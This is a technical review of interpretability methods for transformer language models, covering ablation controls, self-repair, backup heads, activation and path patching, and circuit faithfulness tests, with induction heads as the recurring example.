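| Effect on copying minus effect on addition, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| The same difference, average of the random draws | 0.011 | 0.023 |
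| p-value for that difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

The last three rows concern specificity, meaning whether the heads matter more for copying than for an unrelated task, addition. In GPT-2 small, removing them did about 0.27 nats of damage on addition, roughly two thirds of the damage on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, but 7.8% of random draws would show one at least that large. Huang then ran a larger test with 500 prompts per task, having decided beforehand to report it whatever the outcome. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. Removing the selected heads still did more damage to copying than removing either kind of random draw, so they do matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that they matter more for copying than for addition.

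DistilGPT2 passed the specificity test easily, but the additions are a weak control because neither model can do them. A change in the log-probability of an answer that the model never gives isn't damage to an arithmetic ability. A better control would be a task that the model performs well without copying, but Huang used only the additions.

The locations of the five heads in GPT-2 small are another reason not to assume that they are induction heads. Three are in the first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so no head in the first layer can be one. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* identifies five induction heads in GPT-2 small by their behaviour, and finds that a previous-token head in the fifth layer has the strongest connection to each of them. The induction heads must therefore come after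 the fifth layer, which rules out four of Huang's five. Early heads may affect copying simply because every later head, including the induction heads, receives their output. A large effect on a copying task doesn't show that a head is an induction head, and Huang does not claim that it does.

#### Stricter controls

Researchers commonly compare the heads they remove with random heads from the same layers. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) takes the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaces their outputs with their means, then does the same to random heads from the same layers. This stops a researcher from mistaking the general importance of a layer for the importance of particular heads. It works less well in the first layer or two, where the damage in Xu's tests varied widely between random draws. For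 one task in Pythia 1B, ten draws ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1.

*ObserverBench* (2026) matches the controls more closely. It ranks a model's 784 heads by attention, applies mean ablation to the top 32 on one set of prompts, and keeps eight. It pairs each of the eight with a control head from the same layer that has similar attention behaviour and output size. Output size is matched because removing a larger vector disturbs the residual stream more, whatever the vector encodes. On 256 new prompts, removing the eight heads did much more damage than removing their controls, and zero ablation gave the same ordering.

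### Self-repair

The cases so far risked false positives, but ablation can also produce false negatives. Removing a head may have little effect even though the head contributes a lot to the output in the normal run, because other components compensate.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They measured each attention layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recompute the later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to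 be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

A later attention layer sometimes added more to the answer than it normally did, and later MLPs that normally lower the preferred answer's logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for them.

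Removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead, and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia 1B. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the right token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

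If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

A surprising amount of it involved no other head or MLP taking over. Before a transformer converts the final stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number proportional to its length, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, the change in the logit is:

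$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit of 15. If removing the head shrinks the divisor so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$. The logit falls by only 0.21, even though the outputs of all other components are unchanged. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

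The type of ablation matters here too. On the tokens where one head in Pythia 160M contributed most, resample ablation reduced the divisor in 91% of cases, mean ablation in 99% and zero ablation in all of them. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor at its original value.

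More recent work suggests that some of a model's response to an ablation is part of its normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of the previous layer's contribution. The cancellation grows with the strength of that contribution. If a head's output normally triggers some cancellation, removing the head would also remove the cancellation, so the net loss would be smaller than the head's own contribution. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 has backup heads but lacks this pattern.

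It is less clear how much this applies to induction heads. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. But a model can have several induction heads active at once, so the ability can survive the loss of one without any repair.

### Two interchangeable heads

Suppose a model has two heads that can each copy B on the prompt "A B … A". The model predicts B whenever B has the highest logit. The table gives B's lead, meaning its logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, for two hypothetical designs. In the first, both heads always write, and each adds 2 to the lead. In the second, one head adds 4, and the other is a backup that writes only when the first has not.

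| Heads removed | Lead if both always write | Lead if the second is a backup | Accuracy in both designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| First only | 1 | 3 | 100% |
| Second only | 1 | 3 | 100% |
| Both | −1 | −1 | 0% |

A researcher who removes one head at a time and checks accuracy will conclude that neither head matters, yet the model can't copy when both are removed. In the first design this is a ceiling effect, and the researcher could see each head's effect by measuring the lead instead of accuracy. In the second, removing one head changes neither accuracy nor the lead, so the researcher has to remove both to see that the model depends on them.

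Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found a real case that resembles the first design. They trained a small two-layer model to label an image after seeing two labelled images, one of which belongs to the same class. The model reached 99.99% accuracy, and all eight heads in its second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy to around 98%, while removing any other single head had almost no effect.

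Singh and colleagues then switched off the whole second layer except for one head at a time. The strongest head alone also reached about 98%, and several others did well alone. Heads that attended more strongly to the right label tended to do better alone, a relationship that removing single heads had hidden. They warn against relying only on removing heads.

### Looking for backups

Testing every combination of heads is impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Even ablating heads one at a time becomes difficult in large models, because there are more heads and each test takes more computation. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to test every head grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33.

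Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, narrow the search by starting from heads that researchers already know to be important. They remove that set, $S$, and then look for heads whose removal now matters more than it did before:

$$\text{growth}_u = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ intact})$$

Here $E$ is the size of the change in the model's output when head $u$ is also removed. In the invented backup design, the second head's effect on the lead is 0 with the first head intact and 4 with the first head removed, so the second head is easy to identify. The method needs only two ablated runs per candidate.

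One test used a circuit in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had mapped. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with Mary. Three heads do most of the copying of the right name. Removing all three lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

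The growth score ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed three other heads, chosen to do similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, worse than chance. The score therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

The results beyond this circuit are weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the score with a direct measure of how much each head compensates in twelve cases, including induction. The two agreed in direction in eleven cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. They also tried to complete the induction circuits of eight other models. The heads they selected did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

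Several results suggest that copying depends on more heads than a short list would include. In GPT-2 small, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* replaced the outputs of the five induction heads with averages, which cut the model's gain from copying repeated random tokens by 60.8%. Doing the same to a group of 30 heads identified from the weights alone cut the gain by 94.7%, while matched random groups of 30 typically cut it by only 1.9%. The study attributes the larger loss from the group of 30 than from the five induction heads to redundant heads. But some of the other 25 could instead be heads that the induction heads depend on, such as previous-token heads, and removing the larger group can't distinguish between these explanations.

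*Spectral Probe-Circuits* first removed six heads from Pythia 410M, which cut induction accuracy by 43%. Accuracy fell to zero only when it removed all eleven heads with a strong induction pattern. Removing just one of these heads, which attends mainly to the first token, halved the accuracy. Selecting heads by their main attention pattern would have missed this one.

The forum post *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning* also gives an informal example closer to few-shot learning. Llama 3 8B was given pairs of numbers that follow a rule, such as (28, 59) and (13, 29), where the second number is twice the first plus three. Removing every attention head in layers 10 and 11 did not significantly change the answer, and heads in layer 13 became much more active. When those were removed too, heads in layer 15 became much more active, and the model still answered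 correctly after the layer 15 heads were removed as well. The example covers one rule in one model, without controls, but it shows how far a null result could mislead someone who had removed only a few heads.

### What a positive and a null result license

Suppose a researcher removes ten heads from a model and its log-probability for "Cairo" falls sharply. If the hook is correct and the drop on new prompts is larger than the drop from removing matched heads, the researcher can say that the normal output of these heads helps this model on prompts of this kind. The claim is safer if mean, resample and optimal ablation give similar results, because they insert different values and are unlikely to do the same accidental harm. The heads might still only represent the word "Egypt" in a form that later layers need, so the results don't show that they recognise the task or retrieve the capital.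 To call the heads specific to ICL, the researcher would also have to show that other abilities survive, including the ability to name Egypt's capital when asked directly.

An increase in accuracy after removing a head also shows that the head affects the answer. Xu gave Pythia 1B sentences stating where two people live, then asked about one of them. Removing five heads that attended to the relevant city raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, and Xu's explanation is that their output interfered with the computation that finds the city. The five heads therefore affected the answer without being part of how the model got it right.

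If removing the ten heads has no effect on "Cairo", the rest of the model can give the answer without them. The heads may be irrelevant, they may share the work with others, or they may do all of it in the normal run but have backups that take over when they are removed. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can't always show which explanation is true. They construct a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant head have the same activations and gradients, and removing either one alone has no effect. The two heads differ only once the main head is removed.

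More tests can strengthen the evidence that the heads are irrelevant. They probably do little on these prompts if they add almost nothing directly to the logit of "Cairo", removing them leaves its log-probability unchanged, and removing them along with the heads known to matter does no more damage than removing those known heads alone. The last test can still miss a backup head if the list of heads known to matter is incomplete.

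## What activation patching shows

Activation patching is more selective than ablation, which removes everything an attention head writes. Patching copies a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on a slightly different prompt. Whatever the component represents identically for both prompts stays the same, so only the difference between them can affect the answer.

### One experiment, step by step

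The clean prompt is the capitals prompt, to which the answer is Cairo:

> Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:

The corrupted prompt asks about the same country but shows a different task, so the answer is Africa:

> Greece: Europe, China: Asia, Egypt:

The logit difference (LD) is a convenient measure, and here it is the logit of "Cairo" minus the logit of "Africa". The procedure follows *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), but the numbers are invented.

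1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every head's output. The logit difference is 4.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −4.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved clean output and let the later layers respond. The logit difference is now −2.
4. Express the change as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{-2-(-4)}{4-(-4)} = 0.25$$

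Recovery is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the clean result. It can also be negative. Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every head shows which heads carry the difference between the two prompts. Todd and colleagues select FV heads with a version of this procedure that uses averages over many clean prompts instead of a single saved output.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Researchers can also copy activations the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, and call copying from clean to corrupted denoising. Denoising tests whether a component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the answer in an otherwise corrupted run, while noising tests whether that activation is necessary to keep the answer in an otherwise clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that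 neither result implies the other.

Suppose one head carries the task ("give the capital") and another carries the country. The corrupted prompt now changes both:

> Greece: Europe, China: Asia, Japan:

Restoring only the task gives Tokyo, and restoring only the country gives Africa. Neither patch brings back Cairo, so denoising one head at a time suggests that neither head matters. Noising finds both, because corrupting either one in the clean run loses Cairo. If instead two heads carry the same information about the task and either is enough, the results are reversed:

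| | Restore one head in the corrupted run | Corrupt one head in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads are needed | Cairo does not return | Cairo is lost |
| Either head is enough | Cairo returns | Cairo survives |

This matters for the FV score, which restores one head at a time and so can miss heads that work only in combination.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine noising and denoising to classify connections between components. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, where all inputs are needed, while those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, where any input is enough. Both methods find connections whose contributions add up. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often linked paths with different functions that were all necessary.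 The classification depends on comparable thresholds for noising and denoising. If one is stricter, some additive connections will look like AND or OR gates.

A component that is sufficient in this sense may still depend on earlier components, because its clean activation already includes their effects. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". When random words replace both input words, restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to recover the answer. The neuron depends on the head in the normal run, but the head doesn't have to be restored because the neuron's saved activation already includes the head's contribution.

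### Direct effects and path patching

"Indirect effect" has two meanings in this literature. For Todd and colleagues, a head's indirect effect is the part of the prompt's influence on the answer that passes through that head. Other studies use the term for part of a component's own effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) divides the total effect of patching a component into a direct effect and an indirect effect, which comes from later layers responding to the patch. To isolate the direct effect, the study leaves the corrupted run unchanged until just before the final layer normalisation, then subtracts the component's corrupted output and adds its clean one. If patching a head raises Cairo's lead by 2 and this late swap raises it by 0.5, the remaining 1.5 is the indirect effect.

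Patching a head doesn't identify which later components carry its effect to the answer. The head might affect the answer only through a second head, or it might affect the answer directly while the second head reads its output and amplifies it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

Path patching can distinguish them by letting a patch affect only one chosen component. To test whether a previous-token head feeds an induction head, a researcher would:

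1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save all the outputs.
2. Run the clean prompt with the previous-token head's corrupted output, hold every other component before the induction head at its clean output, and record what the induction head now writes.
3. Run the clean prompt again, insert the recorded output at the induction head, let everything after it respond, and measure the change.

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) explains that holding the other components fixed isolates the effect of one component on another. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) doesn't hold them fixed, so its scores include indirect effects through intermediate heads. It states that a high score therefore doesn't establish direct communication between two heads.

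Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths and used it to test the standard account of induction. Their model had two attention layers and no MLPs, with one previous-token head and two induction heads. They kept the real text on the paths that the account says matter, fed a different, randomly chosen text into all the other paths to the induction heads, and measured how far the loss on each token moved:

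$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change in loss with only the chosen paths intact}}{\text{average change in loss with no path intact}}$$

The four-step circuit explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on ordinary text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths in three stages:

| Paths kept intact | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The standard circuit | 28.2% |
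| Plus paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position | 48.6% |
| Plus matching on several recent tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| Plus copying of earlier tokens that are likely to recur, whatever came before them | 73.5% |

Even in a model this small, the induction heads did considerably more than the standard account describes. The score measures only sufficiency. For example, if a majority vote of identical components determined a model's output, a bare majority of them would score 100%, and the rest would look irrelevant.

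### The corrupted prompt determines what patching can find

Patching can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For the capitals prompt, three corruptions would trace three different things:

| Corrupted prompt | What differs | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Japan: | The country in the question | Components that handle the country |
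| Greece: Europe, China: Asia, Egypt: | The task | Components that distinguish capitals from continents |
| Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt: | The pairing of countries and capitals | Components that depend on correct pairs |

With the first corruption, a head that recognises the task would score zero even if the model needed it to answer. The third corruption, which Todd and colleagues use, would miss a head that only registers that the answers are cities. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) instead keep each example's answer and replace the question, so that "Hot → Cold" becomes "House → Cold".

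Zhang and Nanda tested how much such choices matter, using GPT-2 small and the earlier names task ("Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to"). They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", patching detected at most one of the three heads known to copy the right name. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three. Their explanation is that the first corruption traces which name is repeated, or where the right name appears, while the second traces the names themselves.

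They also compared swapping words with adding random noise to the vectors of the key words, a popular alternative. In the larger GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 for recalling facts such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. The peak was two to five times lower when they swapped in another landmark. In GPT-2 small, the two methods detected different sets of heads, and noise made one early head appear to harm the names task, although it helps with it.

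Noise seems to disrupt the model's normal operation as well as remove information. On clean prompts, the three name-copying heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a word swap, they attended just as strongly to the other name, but after noise they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda regard this as tentative evidence and recommend word swaps wherever the prompts allow.

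### The metric changes the ranking

Probability is a poor measure for finding heads that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the names task. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts with word swaps, the right name's average probability was 0.03, so patching could lower that average by at most 0.03. Patching one of the heads lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection, although both heads were detectable using logit difference. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and neither head was detectable using probability.

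The FV score is a difference in probabilities too, so it could miss heads that suppress the right answer on tasks where the corrupted prompt already gives that answer almost no probability. Probability also exaggerates effects in the middle of its range. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 1% to 7% but a probability of 30% to 76%. A head that always adds the same amount to the right answer's logit would therefore look much more important on some prompts than on others.

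Logit difference avoids these problems and is unaffected by components that raise both answers' logits equally, such as a head that favours all names. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most, but it can produce false positives. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Cairo" a logit of 5 and "Africa" a logit of 9. A patch that only disrupts the model might lower "Africa" to 6 and leave "Cairo" at 5. The logit difference then rises from −4 to −1, which looks like partial recovery even though the logit for "Cairo" has not changed. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

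Accuracy has the same threshold problem here as in ablation, so it is better for confirming that a whole proposed circuit works than for ranking single heads. Since adding a metric takes almost no extra compute, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using several and investigating any disagreement between them.

### Which layer matters?

Patching and ablation can locate the same computation in different parts of a model. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that learns from tables in context, in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*. The model receives rows with known answers plus a new row, and predicts the new row's answer in one pass. The regression version has 18 layers, numbered from 0, and each layer has three attention heads that combine information across a table's columns.

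In the study's first dataset, the answer was $y = a \cdot b + c$. Removing Head 2 had the largest effect at layer 0, where it changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations. But copying Head 2's clean output into a corrupted run had the largest effect at layer 6, at 0.228. The other two heads had patching peaks of similar size, 0.228 at layer 13 and 0.196 at layer 12, although removing either one never had an effect above 0.016 at any layer.

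Gupta and colleagues interpret this as a difference between the layer of greatest necessity and the layer of greatest "restorability". A plausible reason for the gap is that removing an output at layer 0 deprives all 17 later layers of it, while restoring it in a corrupted run supplies only what a single layer could compute, which later layers then combine with corrupted information. A clean output from layer 6 already includes the results of six clean layers. Anyone who names "the layer where it matters" therefore has to specify whether they mean the layer whose output the model can least do without or the layer whose clean output helps a corrupted run most.

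Describing this as one head with two peaks is also questionable. In an ordinary transformer, each layer's heads have their own weights, so Head 2 at layer 0 and Head 2 at layer 6 are different components with the same number.

A second dataset had 50 columns, and the answer was the square of their sum. Removing Head 2 had its largest effect at layer 16 (0.074), but the effect at layer 0 was almost as large (0.066). The apparent move from the first layer to one of the last therefore depends on a small difference between two peaks. The patching results were even harder to interpret. For two of the three heads, the largest effects were negative recoveries (−25.5% and −18.5%), meaning that patching in the clean output moved the prediction further from the clean result. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two runs had diverged too far by those layers for the clean output to fit. They also caution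 that two synthetic datasets can't establish general properties of the model.

One corruption in the study replaced 25 of the 50 columns with random values, but the changes cancelled out in the sum and left the average prediction almost the same. Recovery is calculated by dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted results, so a gap near zero can produce large but meaningless percentages. Gupta and colleagues found that the peaks changed with the random seed and discarded these results.

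The other example is patching a whole layer's residual stream, which restored about 100% of the prediction at every layer. They consider this consistent with a highly distributed representation. But replacing the entire stream puts the rest of the model in the same state as in the clean run, so full recovery is guaranteed wherever the computation takes place.

### Activations outside the normal range

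Patching can put a model into a state that no real prompt would produce, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such states are common. For example, if a model's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the horizontal coordinate of (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove a similar result for almost any shape and measure such divergence in real models with three popular intervention methods.

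Their worked example shows how this can mislead. A small network sorts activations into two classes, A and B, and one of its units computes

$$u = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

$u$ is 0 for every normal input of either class. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B activation, (0, 0, 1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now outputs class A, as intended. But $u$ has risen to 0.5 and is the only active unit, so the network produced this output through a unit that is inactive for real members of class A.

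Divergence is harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which an activation is abnormal, because the output will be the same as without the abnormality. Grant and colleagues argue that the harm also depends on the claim being made. The example above would support "this vector can change the answer" but not "this is how the network recognises class A". They also show that a patch can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so they recommend testing patches in several contexts and reporting how far the activations diverge.

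One paper proposes an extra training term for methods that learn which part of an activation to patch. The term keeps patched activations close to normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, it reduced the divergence between the two without lowering the method's accuracy. The paper notes that this lowers the risk of activating hidden routes through the model but can't eliminate it.

Word swaps reduce the problem for attention heads because the copied output comes from a normal prompt. Function vector extraction does not have this advantage because it inserts averages, as mean ablation does.

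### Patching part of an activation

Some researchers patch a single direction within an activation instead of the whole vector, hoping to find where the model stores one particular fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can succeed even when the model doesn't use the direction. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ through three hidden units:

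$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so the output normally depends only on the third. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the patch leaves the third unit unchanged. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and transfers part of it to the second, which is normally inactive but can affect the output.

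They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the names task. They searched one MLP for the direction that best switched the model's answer to the wrong name, and measured how much of the right name's lead each patch removed:

| What they patched | Share of the lead removed |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
| The single direction | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |

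Patching the whole activation slightly increased the correct name's lead, while patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the lead. Most of that effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the lead by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the same kind of correction, so Makelov and colleagues accept it as a direction the model really uses.

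Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the correction also rejects genuine directions. In the three-unit network, patching the third unit's value from input 5 into the run on input 1 gives the correct output of 5. After the correction the output is only 1.8, so the unit that determines the output would count as an illusion. They add that the direction in GPT-2 small changed the model's top answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In their view, these cases are facts about the geometry of activations and shouldn't be called illusions.

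The first objection shows that a drop after the correction isn't enough to dismiss a direction. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the roles of the three units artificial, because rotating the hidden layer swaps them. They anticipate the second objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so a consistent shift of nearly half the lead is meaningful even if it seldom changes the top answer.

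The comparison with the whole MLP is more persuasive than either point. When the names change position, the MLP's full activation changes, and patching in that full change did not favour the wrong name. The MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because they expect directions like the patched one in every MLP between two communicating components, and all of those MLPs would have to hold cancelling signals. A researcher who patches part of a head's output can make the same comparison by patching the whole output as well.

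## From a causal effect to an explanation of what a head does

Ablation and patching can both show that a head helps a model answer "Cairo" without showing whether the head recognises the task, carries the word "Egypt" or just makes city names more likely. To explain what the head does, a researcher needs a description that predicts the head's behaviour on other prompts and under other interventions, plus evidence against the alternatives.

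### Five levels of claim

| Level | What a researcher might find | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The head attends to the example answers more strongly when the model answers correctly | Whether this attention affects the answer |
| Decodable information | A simple classifier can tell from the head's output whether the task is capitals or continents | Whether later layers use this information |
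| Intervention effect | Replacing the head's output makes "Cairo" less likely, more so than replacing matched heads | Whether the head matters for everything the model does |
| Task-specific effect | The same replacement does little damage to other abilities | What the head contributes to this task |
| Described role | The head carries the instruction "give the capital", and moving its output into a continents prompt changes "Africa" to "Cairo", as predicted | Whether another description predicts the same results |

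Researchers call the classifier a probe. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property of interest. For example, a probe for parts of speech might rely on word frequency. Even if the model encodes the property, later layers may never use it.

Intervening on a head can also have a clear effect even when the head does not fit its description, as Quirke found for a head that mattered for clock-time arithmetic.

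In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a coarser scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on the next. They argue that circuit studies usually measure the average effect of an ablation over a set of prompts, then make the stronger claim that the circuit is the key mediator of the behaviour. A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as what the model would have answered on this prompt if the head had not recognised the task. We can rerun the model on the same prompt with a given replacement vector and get an exact answer, but "had not recognised the task" doesn't specify which vector to use.

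Causal conclusions also depend on assumptions that the experiment may not test. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate dormant pathways, and the metric reflects the property of interest. None of the ten papers they audited had a section stating such assumptions, and five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating their assumptions. A follow-up audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles and abstracts, so they were very unlikely to find one.

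### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is a claim about many components at once, and it needs tests of its own. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's performance on a task, and $F(C)$ its performance when only the circuit $C$ works normally and everything else receives replacement activations. The three standard requirements are:

- Faithfulness: the circuit performs like the model, so $F(C) \approx F(M)$.
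- Completeness: the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task, including backups. If a researcher removes any part $K$ of the circuit from both the circuit and the model, they should suffer equally, so $F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$.
- Minimality: the circuit contains nothing superfluous. For every component $v$, there is some set $K$ of other components such that removing $v$ after $K$ clearly changes the circuit's performance.

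Two interchangeable copying heads show why faithfulness, completeness and minimality are all needed. A circuit with only one of them is faithful, because one head is enough to copy. It isn't complete, because removing that head stops the circuit from copying, while the full model can still copy using the other. A circuit with both heads is complete, but removing either one alone has no effect, so both would fail a simple test of minimality. The definition of minimality therefore allows other components to be removed before the head being tested.

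A circuit with 20 components has over a million possible subsets, so researchers often use simpler checks. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) removed the whole circuit to see whether the model could still do the task, and measured minimality as the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps. They tested five Pythia models on a copying task. The prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others.

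Faithfulness scores depend heavily on what the test leaves intact. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, even those outside the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) constructs pairs of circuits of the same size in which the one with the better faithfulness score is worse at reproducing the intact model's behaviour on new inputs. According to the paper, this happens because replacing everything outside a circuit changes the conditions in which the circuit operates.

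### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a stated hypothesis about how a computation works, which can be much more detailed than a list of components. If a head's output really depends only on the previous token, its outputs on any two texts with the same previous token should be interchangeable. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits and measures how much of the model's performance survives:

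1. State which information each part of the computation depends on.
2. Rewrite the model so that each path can receive its own input. With the same input everywhere, the rewritten model gives exactly the original output.
3. Run it on a text, but feed a different, randomly chosen text into every path that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.
4. Compare the loss with that of the original model and of a model whose studied heads receive only the other text:

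$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The result can be negative or exceed 100%, because a scrubbed model can do worse than the ablated one or better than the original.

Researchers used this method to test the standard induction circuit in a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. They used attention patterns to identify two induction heads and one previous-token head. They ran the tests on ordinary web text, but only at tokens after which induction tends to be especially helpful. The model's original loss at these positions was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads were given a different text, leaving a difference of 0.053 for a hypothesis to recover.

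The standard account makes a claim about each of an induction head's three inputs. The values, which determine what the head copies, should depend only on the attended token. The queries should depend only on the current token, and the keys only on what the previous-token head copied from one position back. The researchers tested each claim separately, then all three together:

| Hypothesis | Values | Queries | Keys | All three |
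|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard circuit | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
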